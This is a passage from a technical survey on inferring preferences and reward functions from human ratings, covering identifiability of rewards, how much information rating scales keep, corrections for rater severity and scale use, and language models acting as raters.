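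Response times would not always determine which chatbot ranks higher. If the user had a stricter standard, with the cut-point at 0.5, the bold chatbot would get more yeses (31% against 27%) but also more of the quickest noes. Neither chatbot would then have the better balance of yeses and noes at every speed, so the ranking would be undetermined.

Response times are also hard to interpret in the middle of a longer scale, because an item that moves away from one cut-point approaches another. Liu and Netzer tested the method in an online survey of about 4,000 people. With two levels, it could rank most of the pairs of groups they compared on happiness, about half of those on trust and economic preferences, and none of those on political attitudes. With three levels, it could not rank any of the pairs. They suggest a yes-or-no follow-up question for people who choose a middle level.

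Response times are harder to interpret for AI ratings because a long answer takes longer to read. Liu and Netzer adjust for each person's general speed, using the time the person took to answer a question about marital status. A developer would also have to adjust for the length and difficulty of each item.

### What judgements of whole runs leave open

A robot usually has to work out the reward for each step from judgements of whole runs. Skalse and colleagues prove to what extent an unlimited number of these judgements can determine a reward function.

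One kind of change to the reward always goes undetected. Suppose the robot gains an extra point whenever it picks up a cup and loses one whenever it puts a cup down. If it starts and ends every run with empty hands, the extra points cancel and every run's return stays the same. More generally, *potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less, and this never changes which behaviour is best.

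Skalse and colleagues compare several kinds of data by asking which changes to the rewards would leave each kind the same. None of them reveals the rewards for steps that never occur, as in the example of the kitchen with steel cups.

| Unlimited data about complete runs | Changes to the reward function that remain undetected |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every run | Potential shaping that changes no return |
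| Comparisons with noise of a known form | The same, plus potential shaping that changes every return by an equal amount |
| Choices between gambles over runs | All of the above, plus multiplying every reward by the same positive number |
| Comparisons without noise | At least all of the above |

Comparisons without noise can be far less informative than the third row suggests. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, such comparisons between parts of runs determine the reward function up to its unit. In others, the rewards can be changed freely without affecting the comparisons, as long as their order and zero point stay the same.

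Noise makes comparisons more informative because a person who errs more often on close pairs reveals how close each pair is. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Skalse and colleagues use, the log odds of preferring one run to another are proportional to the difference between their returns. If the owner prefers run A to run B 73% of the time and run C to run B 95% of the time, the log odds are 1.0 and 2.9, so C's return exceeds B's by about three times as much as A's does. Without noise, both percentages would be 100%, and the two differences in return could not be compared.

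Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the noise were normally distributed instead, the same two percentages would imply that C's lead is 2.7 times A's. If some pairs were harder to compare than others, the percentages might have little to do with distance.

A similar conclusion seems to hold for ratings, which their theorems don't cover. In the ordered logit with a noise scale of 1, the log odds of a rating above *k* equal the run's utility minus a cut-point, *u* − *c*ₖ. Subtracting the log odds for one run from those for another removes the cut-point and leaves the difference in utility. If the owner would rate one run 4 or higher half the time and another 90% of the time, the second is better by 2.2 units. If the owner always gave the same run the same rating, the ratings would show only which two cut-points each run's utility falls between,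 or that it lies below the lowest or above the highest.

But Bond and Lang's objection still holds when ratings are noisy. The sum *u* + ε is below *c*ₖ exactly when e^*u* × e^ε is below e^*c*ₖ. An owner with utility *u* and noise of constant size therefore gives the same ratings as an owner with utility e^*u* and noise that grows in proportion to it. So we can infer distances between utilities from ratings only if we already know how the noise varies along the scale.

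Choices between gambles would distinguish these two owners if both want the highest expected utility. For example, they could choose between a run with *u* = 0 for certain and a coin toss between runs with *u* = −1 and *u* = 1. The first owner is indifferent. For the second, the certain run is worth 1 and the toss is worth (0.37 + 2.72)/2 ≈ 1.54, so she takes the toss.

### Separating wants from mistakes

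All these models specify how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such a specification. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including every bias. The observer sees only the behaviour, but knows it completely. Even then, every reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour.

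Giving a rating is a kind of behaviour, so the argument applies to raters too. Suppose the owner gives the fast run a 4 and the slow run a 5. Four different explanations predict these same scores: she prefers the slow run and reports this faithfully; she prefers the fast run and uses the scale backwards; she has no preference and gives these ratings out of habit; or she cares only about giving these particular ratings.

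Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Reversing both parts of the faithful explanation gives the backwards one and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The habit explanation needs only a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain in some form, so it is close to the simplest possible. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a language in which the faithful explanation had the shortest program.

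They also argue, without a proof, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers' preferences would have to include how much of each price was a mistake.

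Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's preferences and errors.

Some of these assumptions are easy to justify for ratings. If the instructions define 5 as excellent and the rater has read them, she is unlikely to be using the scale backwards. If raters try to make themselves understood, as Plant suggests, she is also unlikely to be rating purely out of habit.

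Systematic errors are harder to exclude. Suppose a user gives higher ratings to longer answers. She may value detail, or she may mistake length for quality and regret it once someone points this out. More ratings of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well. Using a standard ordered-response model amounts to assuming the first, because the model treats only unpredictable variation as error and every consistent influence as part of what she wants. The same problem arises when a rater consistently misjudges runs because she saw only part of them.

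Asking the user whether length misled her would help, but her answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values.

### When a prior is enough for a decision

In Bayesian terms, Armstrong and Mindermann's point is that the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is undefined until one assigns probabilities to the planners. A Bayesian can accept this and assign those probabilities. The ordered-response model is one way to assign them, and a designer can widen it to include other ways raters might use the scale.

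In the earlier example, the owner's 4 for the fast run raised the probability that she wanted speed from 50% to 70%. Suppose the designer now allows that she might be using the scale backwards. If she is as likely to use it backwards as not, the 4 is no evidence of what she wants, and the probability stays at 50%. If the chance that she uses it backwards is 1%, the 4 raises the probability to 69%. Ratings alone can't justify assuming 1% rather than 50%, but a designer who wrote the instructions and watched her read them has good reason to assume 1%.

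The prior doesn't have to be exact, because the robot only has to choose between hurrying and slowing down. With the utilities in that example, hurrying is better whenever the probability that the owner wants speed is above 56%. A rating of 4 raises the probability above that threshold if the prior was above about 35%. Two designers who started at 40% and 80% would therefore both program the robot to hurry after a 4, even though they would still disagree about how likely the owner is to want speed.

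Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure allows a similar argument without a prior over scales. A developer who is confident that the user's *C* is at most 0.20 can choose the cautious chatbot, since no relabelling within that limit reverses the order of the averages. If the limit is 0.30, the ratings don't determine the choice.

This reply fails when the decision depends on a part of the prior that the ratings can't change. If a designer thinks it equally likely that the user values long answers and that length misleads her, a million more ratings will leave those odds at one to one. They will only make the designer more certain that longer answers get higher ratings.

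## How much is lost when a judgement is cut to five levels

A five-level scale can discard a little information or a great deal, depending on how consistent the rater is. If the owner's judgement of the same run varies from one evening to the next, her ratings can keep about 92% of the information that exact judgements would give. If her judgement never varies, two runs in the same band always get the same rating, so repeated ratings never show which one she prefers.

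### When the judgement varies

Suppose the owner watches a recording of one run on many evenings. Each time, her judgement is the run's utility *u* plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If she could report each judgement exactly, the average of *n* reports would estimate *u* with a variance of 1/*n*. If she can report only one of five levels, a designer needs more ratings for the same precision.

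A rating is evidence about *u* because the probabilities of the levels change when *u* changes. Write φ for the height of the normal curve. If *u* rises slightly, level *k* gains probability at its lower edge and loses some at its upper edge, so its probability P(*k*) changes at a rate of φ(*c*ₖ₋₁ − *u*) − φ(*c*ₖ − *u*). *Fisher information*, the standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, combines these rates:

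information per rating = Σ [φ(*c*ₖ₋₁ − *u*) − φ(*c*ₖ − *u*)]² / P(*k*)

The sum runs over all the levels. Each term is divided by P(*k*) because a given change in probability is easier to detect at a rare level than at a common one. With many ratings, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by the total information. An exact judgement has an information of 1, so the formula gives the share of information that is kept.

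With five levels, the best cut-points lie 0.38 and 1.24 above and below *u*. The curve's height is 0.3708 at the inner cut-points and 0.1839 at the outer ones.

- Levels 1 and 5 each have a probability of 0.1067 and contribute 0.1839² / 0.1067 = 0.317.
- Levels 2 and 4 each have a probability of 0.2444 and contribute (0.3708 − 0.1839)² / 0.2444 = 0.143.
- Level 3 contributes nothing, because a small rise in *u* adds as much probability at one edge as it removes at the other.

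The total is 2 × (0.317 + 0.143) = 0.92. The table shows the result for other scales.

| Levels | Best cut-points, relative to *u* | Share of information kept | Ratings equivalent to 100 exact judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 109 |
| 6 | 0, ±0.66, ±1.45 | 94% | 106 |

These shares and cut-points come from *Optimal Grouping Criteria*, a thesis chapter about gauges that sort factory parts by size. In *Note on Grouping*, D. R. Cox (1957) had already asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. In *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, Eubank (1982) explains that Cox's criterion amounts to minimising the variance within groups. For a normal distribution, this gives the same cut-points as keeping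 the most information about the mean.

The bands needn't be exactly the right widths. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) shows that when a signal is transmitted using five levels, the smallest possible mean squared error is 0.080 of the signal's variance, which is the 8% missing from the table. Equally spaced levels raise the error only to 0.082. The shape of the noise also matters little. With logistic noise, five levels that the rater uses equally often keep 96%.

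Ratings lose more information about how much judgements vary than about their mean. The best five-level scale for estimating the mean keeps 66% of the information about the standard deviation. A scale designed for the standard deviation keeps 82%, with cut-points further out, at 1.14 and 2.00 on either side of the mean. The loss matters in cases like the steady and erratic robots, where a designer can't compare the means correctly without estimating the spreads.

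### Badly placed cut-points

All these figures assume that the cut-points surround the item's utility, which can't be true of every item at once. Suppose the five-level scale suits an average run. A run whose utility is higher by two standard deviations of the noise gets a 5 on 78% of occasions, and its ratings keep 56% of the information. At three standard deviations, 96% of the ratings are 5s, and they keep only a fifth of the information.

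Raters can also leave most of the scale unused. If the owner gives only 4s and 5s, and nine ratings in ten are 5s, the cut-point lies 1.28 below *u*, where the curve's height is 0.1755. The share kept is 0.1755² / (0.9 × 0.1) = 34%, so she would need nearly three ratings to match one exact judgement. If 99 in 100 are 5s, the share falls to 7%.

Ratings often crowd at the top of the scale. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) studied an online platform that changed its scale for rating drivers several times. On one of the finer scales, about 93% of ratings fell into the top two levels, "Extraordinaire" and "Parfait", which mean almost the same thing. If passengers treated the two words as interchangeable, the formula gives a share of about 28% for a driver with that mix of ratings.

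The same study checked how well a driver's current rating predicted the tone of the next ten written reviews. On the platform's original two-level scale, ratings explained only 0.5% of the variation in tone, and the later scales were more informative. The reviews are a noisy measure of quality, so even a very good scale would have explained only part of the variation.

A developer can move the cut-points by changing the question. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, give the example of asking whether an essay is "better than good" instead of "better than average". If nearly every essay is better than average, the stricter question splits them more evenly.

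### When the judgement never varies

Now suppose the owner always judges a run the same way. If her band for a 4 extends from 0.5 to 1.5, runs with utilities of 0.6 and 1.4 both get a 4, and rating them again adds no information. The formula for information doesn't help here because it describes how precision improves as noisy ratings accumulate.

Ratings of other runs can sometimes show which of two equally rated runs the owner prefers, if the same reward function applies to all of them. Suppose that when nothing breaks, she gives a 4 to runs of up to six minutes and a 3 to slightly longer ones. When one cup breaks, she switches from 4 to 3 at four minutes. A six-minute run without a breakage and a four-minute run with one therefore have the same utility, so a broken cup lowers her utility as much as two extra minutes do. We can infer this without knowing the size of the step from 3 to 4,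 but only if there are runs close to the boundary and the reward function is a weighted sum of minutes and breakages.

Without such shared structure, the tie remains. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) draws this distinction for two-level answers. Error-free answers can still reveal the relative sizes of unknown weights if each answer depends on a different mixture of them, but when each answer concerns a single entry in a table of users and items, recovering the entries requires noise.

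### How noise can separate tied items

Medo and Wakeling (2010), in *The effect of discrete vs. continuous-valued ratings on reputation and ranking systems*, explain why noise in raters' judgements makes the average rating more accurate for an item whose true quality is 3.4. Raters who make no errors all round this to 3, so their average is wrong by 0.4 however many of them there are. If each rater's judgement is instead off by a random amount of up to half a point in either direction, about 60% of them give a 3 and 40% give a 4, and the average is 3.4. Engineers also add noise to a signal before rounding it, a technique called *dither*.

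In Medo and Wakeling's simulations, 1,000 raters each scored about 100 of 1,000 items from 1 to 5. Estimates of quality were very poor when raters made no errors, and improved as errors grew, though in some cases very large errors made them worse again. One of the four estimation methods gave much less weight to raters who disagreed with the consensus. It was the best when raters could give any number, but on the five-level scale it was the worst until the least accurate raters' errors reached about two points. The raters it weighted most heavily were the most accurate individually, but they all made the same rounding errors. A developer who discards raters for small disagreements could lose precision in the same way.

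According to the formula, each rating of an item in the middle of a band gives the most information when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3 of a step. About one rating in ten then falls on a neighbouring level. If the noise is 0.1 of a step, only about one rating in 1.7 million does, so in practice the item stays tied with everything else in its band. If the noise is a whole step, the designer needs about five times as many ratings as at 0.3 of a step.

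How much noise is useful also depends on how many ratings are collected. Garg and Johari, in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2018), consider ratings that are either positive or negative. If better items always have a higher chance of a positive rating, enough ratings will put every pair in the right order. If raters approve all of the better half and none of the worse half, items within each half stay tied no matter how many ratings they get. But this second pattern does comparatively well when each item gets only a few ratings, because it quickly separates the best items from the worst.

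Noise can even make it possible to recover preferences that could not be recovered without it. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies a table of how much each user likes each film, where a few underlying factors determine the values. Without noise, very different tables can produce exactly the same likes and dislikes, even if every user rates every film. The paper proves that if the ratings contain suitable noise of a known form, a sample of likes and dislikes is enough to estimate the table accurately, sometimes as accurately as exact scores would allow.

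They also tested the method on real film ratings from 1 to 5, reducing each to positive or negative. It did significantly better than a standard method that used all five levels as plain numbers. The two methods also model the ratings differently, so the result doesn't show that discarding levels helps, only that a good model of two levels can do better than a poor model of five.

### Raters with different cut-points

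Even if every rater is consistent, a group with different cut-points can separate items that a single rater would leave tied. Villemaud and colleagues worked out how many raters this takes. In their model, *n* items have unknown scores between 0 and 1, and each rater has an unknown threshold in the same range. A rater approves an item exactly when its score is above that threshold. Everyone agrees on the order of the items, and nobody makes errors. Raters arrive one at a time, and the platform chooses which items each rates.

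The first rater divides the items into an approved group and a rejected group. Each later rater can split one more group, the one whose scores lie on both sides of that rater's threshold. A complete ranking therefore needs a threshold between every pair of neighbouring items.

Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of raters needed for a complete ranking is infinite, even with two items. If the scores and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that *m* raters have failed to separate the two items is 2/(*m* + 2). That is 17% after 10 raters and 2% after 100. The expected number of raters is the sum of these probabilities for *m* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, or 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 2/5 + …, which grows without limit. The platform will almost certainly separate the items eventually, but their scores may be so close that it needs an enormous number of raters to do so.

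A nearly complete ranking has a finite cost. Villemaud and colleagues take the two most different orders that fit the ratings and add up how many places each item moves between them. One tied pair adds 2 to this total. If the number of raters *m* grows in proportion to the number of items, the total also grows in proportion, so items are typically within a constant number of places of their true rank. If *m* grows faster than *n*, the expected total approaches

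2*n*²/*m* × *D*

where *D* measures the mismatch between the distributions of scores and thresholds, and equals 1 when they are the same. To keep the total constant, *m* must grow with *n*². For 100 items and no mismatch, 10,000 raters leave a total of about 2, equivalent to one tied pair. They must give at least 10,000 ratings between them, since a rater who rates nothing reveals nothing. Sorting 100 items completely by comparisons takes fewer than 600 answers, because the number of comparisons grows only with *n* log *n*.

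Asking better questions can't close much of this gap. Villemaud and colleagues' algorithm searches for each rater's threshold by having them rate an item near the middle of the current ranking, then a higher or lower one depending on the answer. It uses about log *n* ratings per rater, so its total is only a logarithmic factor above the minimum. In simulations with about 50 or more items, the remaining uncertainty matched the theory.

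The mismatch *D* measures how badly the cut-points are placed across a group of raters. If thresholds are spread evenly but nearly all the items lie in the top quarter of the range, only one rater in four has a useful threshold. *D* is then about 4, and the platform needs four times as many raters.

A five-level scale gives each rater four thresholds instead of one. If the thresholds are independent, one rater is as informative as four raters with one threshold each, and the example needs 2,500 raters instead of 10,000. The number of raters needed still grows with *n*².

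This is of limited use for learning an individual's preferences, because it assumes that all raters share one order. The kitchen robot's owner has only her own four cut-points, so if she never errs, her ratings can sort runs into at most five groups. Her neighbours' ratings would help to order the runs within a group only if the neighbours wanted what she wants.

Noise helps ranking in Medo and Wakeling's model because their raters all round at the same points, so without noise nothing separates the items in a band. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise to make ranking harder. In their model, raters have different thresholds, which already separate such items. For two items with scores of 0.50 and 0.51, one rater in 100 has a threshold between them, and that rater settles the order by approving only the better item. If each rater's threshold instead changed at random from one item to the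 next, each rater would have a 51% chance of approving the better item and a 50% chance of approving the worse one. It would then take about 20,000 raters for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

### How many levels are worth having

With ideal cut-points, adding levels always preserves more information, but the gains soon become small. With other cut-points, an extra level can reduce the information kept. Two levels with the cut-point at *u* keep 64% of the information, whereas three levels with cut-points two standard deviations above and below *u* keep 26%. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, also found in simulations that fewer options can be better than more.

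People also have to be able to use the extra levels. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimates how much film ratings reveal about people's preferences. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which people rated the same films twice, and calculates how much one rating reduces uncertainty about the other. If a person's preference stays the same and the errors in the two ratings are independent, a rating contains at least this much information about the preference.

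The estimated information per rating was 0.42 bits on a two-level scale, 0.83 on a six-level scale and 0.81 on a ten-level scale. It nearly doubled between two levels and six, then stopped increasing. A six-level rating can carry up to 2.6 bits, so these ratings carried about a third of the maximum. The estimates would be too high if people remembered their earlier ratings.

Finer scales take longer to use, so Kluver and colleagues also estimated the information gathered per second. It was 0.108 bits for two levels and 0.188 for ten. These figures imply about 3.9 seconds for a two-level rating and 4.3 for a ten-level one, so the extra information more than made up for the extra time. But the estimates combine data from two separate studies, and Kluver and colleagues noted that nobody had yet randomly assigned people to different scales and had them rate the same films twice.

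These results suggest that five levels are a reasonable choice, although the re-rating data didn't include a five-level scale. R4's participants also chose very different numbers of levels for themselves.

Extra levels help more if the analysis makes full use of them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered on an eleven-level scale. They used the answers of a few people from one half of the group to predict the distribution of answers in the other half. One method averaged these answers and adjusted the result towards the typical distribution. The other was a neural network that learned how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

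With two levels, the network needed about 17 people to match the averaging method with 18. With five levels it needed 44% fewer people, and with eleven levels 54% fewer. To estimate the share of people who answer 3 or lower, averaging only counts whether each answer is above 3, so it treats a 4 and a 5 alike. The network can learn that a 4 from a harsh rater suggests others will give a 5.

To achieve this gain, the network has to learn from questions that many more people have answered. Kagrecha and colleagues also tested measures closer to those used in training reward models, and with these, five levels gave a saving of 29%. In their example of 10,000 questions with 20 answers each, counting the training answers reduces this saving to 20%. They created the two-level and five-level answers by merging levels of the eleven-level ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered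 on a shorter scale.

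## Whether differences in scale use can be estimated and removed

A 4 for the fast run raised the probability from 50% to 70% that the kitchen robot's owner wanted speed, but only because the designer treated her cut-points as known. She may be stricter or more lenient than the designer assumed.

| Owner | Cut-points | Chance of a 4 if she wants speed | Chance of a 4 if she wants care | Belief in "speed" after a 4 |
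|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 50% |
| As assumed | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.245 | 0.107 | 70% |
| Strict | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.195 | 0.047 | 81% |

A lenient owner who wanted speed would probably have given the run a 5, so a 4 from her is no evidence either way. If the designer thinks the owner is equally likely to be strict or lenient, the 4 raises the designer's belief to 62%.

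*Severity* is how far a rater's scores lie below other people's for items of equal quality. *Scale use* covers both severity and a preference for the middle or the ends of the scale. Severity matters less once an owner has rated many different runs, because it lowers all her ratings together and hardly affects which runs she seems to prefer. It matters a great deal when a developer pools ratings from many people who have each rated only a few items.

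### A shift and a stretch for each person

Market researchers met this problem in customer surveys, where some people use only the middle of the scale and others only one end. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, proposed a Bayesian model that estimates each person's habits along with their opinions. The equations here follow bayesm's *MCMC Algorithm for Multivariate Ordinal Data with Scale Usage Heterogeneity*, the manual page for free software that fits the model. Person *i* has an unobserved answer to question *j*:

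*y*ᵢⱼ = μⱼ + τᵢ + σᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the typical answer to the question, and the normally distributed term *z*ᵢⱼ describes how this person's view differs from the typical one. The *shift* τᵢ raises or lowers all of the person's answers, and the *stretch* σᵢ spreads them out or squeezes them together.

As in the ordered-response model, cut-points turn this answer into a rating. They are the same for everyone, and the upper limit of level *d* is

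*c*_d = *a* + *bd* + *ed*²

If *e* is zero, the steps are equal. If *e* is positive, each step is wider than the one below it.

Suppose three people hold identical views of three robots, with *z* equal to −2, 0 and 2. The typical answer is 0 for each robot, and the cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Person | Shift | Stretch | Unobserved answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | 0 | 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 5 |
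| Prefers the middle | 0 | 0.5 | −1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Prefers a narrow range and is severe | −1 | 0.5 | −2, −1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |

Subtracting each person's shift and dividing by their stretch recovers the same three views. The shifts and stretches are unknown, however, so the model also needs a distribution for them:

(τᵢ, ln σᵢ) ~ Normal(φ, Λ)

This makes the model *hierarchical*. The matrix Λ describes how much people's habits vary, and the model estimates it from everyone's answers. The average shift in φ is 0, and the average of ln σ equals its variance, which makes 1 the most common stretch. When a person has answered only a few questions, the shared distribution keeps the estimates of their habits close to the typical values. This isn't enough for very short surveys, and the bayesm manual warns against fitting the model to data with only a few questions.

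Differences in scale use can make unrelated opinions look related. If two opinions are independent, and the opinions and people's shifts each have a variance of 1, the answers will have a correlation of 0.5. In a customer satisfaction survey, Rossi and colleagues found that the correlations changed greatly after they adjusted for scale use and for the coarseness of the levels. The adjusted ratings were also more closely related to what customers bought, which is better evidence for the adjustment than a good fit to the ratings.

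The method has a weakness that more data can't fix. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, object that it mistakes real differences of opinion for differences in scale use. A customer who is delighted with everything gives the same high ratings as a lenient one, and the method treats both as lenient.

### The many-facet Rasch model

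Educational testing has its own standard model, because an essay's grade should not depend on who marked it. The *many-facet Rasch model* gives the log odds that a rater chooses level *k* over the level just below it:

log[P(*k*)/P(*k* − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

θₙ is the quality of output *n*. δᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*, since it may be harder to score well on, say, accuracy than on fluency. ρⱼ is the severity of rater *j*. τₖ is a *threshold*, which describes how hard it is to move up from level *k* − 1 to level *k*. (In Rossi and colleagues' model, τ was the shift.)

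Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 4 is 1.65 times as likely as a 3. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log odds are 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a 4 is 0.61 times as likely as a 3. The first rater's expected rating is 3.87 and the second's is 3.00.

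The thresholds differ slightly from the cut-points of the ordered logit because they determine the odds between two neighbouring levels, while the cut-points determine the odds of being above a level. The more important difference is that the basic Rasch model has a shift for each rater but no stretch. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) uses a version that gives each rater a separate set of thresholds. In this version, a rater with widely spaced thresholds stays in the middle of the scale over a wide range of quality.

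### Why raters have to overlap

Severity can be estimated separately from quality because each cancels in a different comparison. If two people score the same output on the same question, θ and δ cancel, and the difference in their log odds is the difference in their severity. If one person scores two outputs on the same question, her severity cancels, and the difference in log odds is the difference in the outputs' quality.

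If two households each rate only their own robot, we cannot use the ratings to compare the robots' quality or the owners' severity. Adding 1 to both the first robot's quality and its owner's severity leaves the probability of every rating the same. If the first robot gets higher ratings, it may be better or its owner may be more lenient, and we could not tell which, however many such ratings we had. A third person who rated both robots would connect the two households and make the comparisons possible. The connection can also be indirect, so Anna and Clara can be compared if Anna and Ben both rated one item and Ben and Clara both rated another.

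Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting several ratings per output, such as three to five, but caution that this isn't enough if one group of raters scores one set of outputs and another group scores the rest. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) also derives conditions for how papers should be assigned to reviewers, for a method that allows a curved relation between quality and score.

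Randomly assigning raters to robots partly substitutes for overlap, because large groups of raters will then be about equally severe on average. This helps in comparing two robots but doesn't correct any one person's score.

### Nineteen summarisers and fifteen raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied their version of the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected in an early experiment on learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. One source was human writers, and another copied an article's first three sentences. The dataset had 6,312 ratings.

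At least two people had scored 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more than small ones. Raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but kappa was lower because most scores were 7s, so chance alone would produce a great deal of agreement.

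In the fitted models, three raters were mostly lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stayed near the middle of the scale. Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems. T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest average score of any model, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters had scored them.

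That conclusion requires a common scale for all 19 systems, which their analysis doesn't clearly provide. They fitted a separate model to each system's ratings, after finding that they could not estimate a single model with system as an additional term. A Rasch model, like an ordered logit, has no natural zero, so they had to set the zero separately in each fit.

Suppose Systems A and B are fitted separately, and each fit sets the average severity of its raters to zero. System A has a quality of 1.0 and raters with severities of 1 and 2. System B has a quality of 0.5 and raters with severities of −1 and 0. The fits estimate A's quality as 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and B's as 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The better system ranks lower because its raters were stricter, which is the error the correction was supposed to remove.

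Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the same people rated every system about equally often, and the zeros should roughly match. But severity would then have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, so it could hardly explain a large change in the ranking. The change may come from small differences between the zeros, from the crowding of scores at 7, or from noise, since each fit used only about 330 ratings on average to estimate a severity and six thresholds for every rater who took part. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept, and it does show that the choice of model can change which system ranks first.

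### Language models as raters

Two scales fitted separately can be compared if they have something in common. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared people and language models this way. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. The ratings describe hatefulness rather than what the rater wants, but the measurement problem is the same.

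Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale to the models' answers and another to people's. They shifted the human scale by a constant so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The two scales ranked the comments very similarly, with a correlation of 0.916, but agreed less well on distances. Questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further up the models' scale than people's, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models would answer yes.

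They used a different link to estimate the models' severity. They fixed the hatefulness of 70 comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values from the human data, and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which here means they were more likely to call a given comment hateful. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

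Correcting for severity can't fix thresholds that are in the wrong order. A level is the most likely answer only when the comment's score, adjusted for question and rater, lies between the threshold for entering that level and the threshold for leaving it. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, many thresholds were in the wrong order, so some levels were not the most likely answer for any comment. The models still agreed well with one another on violence, at 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can therefore agree even when the levels they use don't correspond to steadily increasing amounts of what is being rated.

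In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), seventeen small open-weight language models rated the quality of 1,600 news summaries from one to five, scoring each for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already scored the same summaries. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the people and another to the language models, setting the average quality, severity and difficulty to zero in each. They compared the results mainly by correlation, which doesn't depend on either scale's zero or unit, so separate fits are less of a problem here than in a ranking of 19 systems.

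After both corrections for severity, the correlation between the two sets of quality estimates was only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 between the three experts and the seven largest models, so much of the disagreement came from the weaker judges on both sides. Some raters being uniformly stricter cannot explain any of the disagreement, because the corrections had already removed that effect.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far each summary's ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. The two groups had large gaps on different summaries, and the correlation between their gaps was 0.145. Fitting one model to all the ratings raised the correlation only to 0.170. The language models were particularly weak at judging consistency with the article. Correcting for average severity would not show a developer which of the language models' scores to distrust.

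### Giving everyone the same thing to judge

A researcher can also measure scale use directly, with questions whose true answer is the same for everybody. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced *anchoring vignettes* for this purpose. In one survey, people rated how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns, on five levels from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and then rated several imaginary people without clean drinking water on the same scale. One, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to solve the problem and seems sure to win. Another, Moses, can't vote and suffers in silence.

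The same method could be used with robots. Suppose two owners watch the same recordings of a poor run and a good run. The first owner rates the recordings 2 and 4, and her own robot 3. The second rates them 3 and 5, and his own robot 4. Both owners placed their own robot between the two recordings, so they may have rated their robots differently only because one is a more severe rater.

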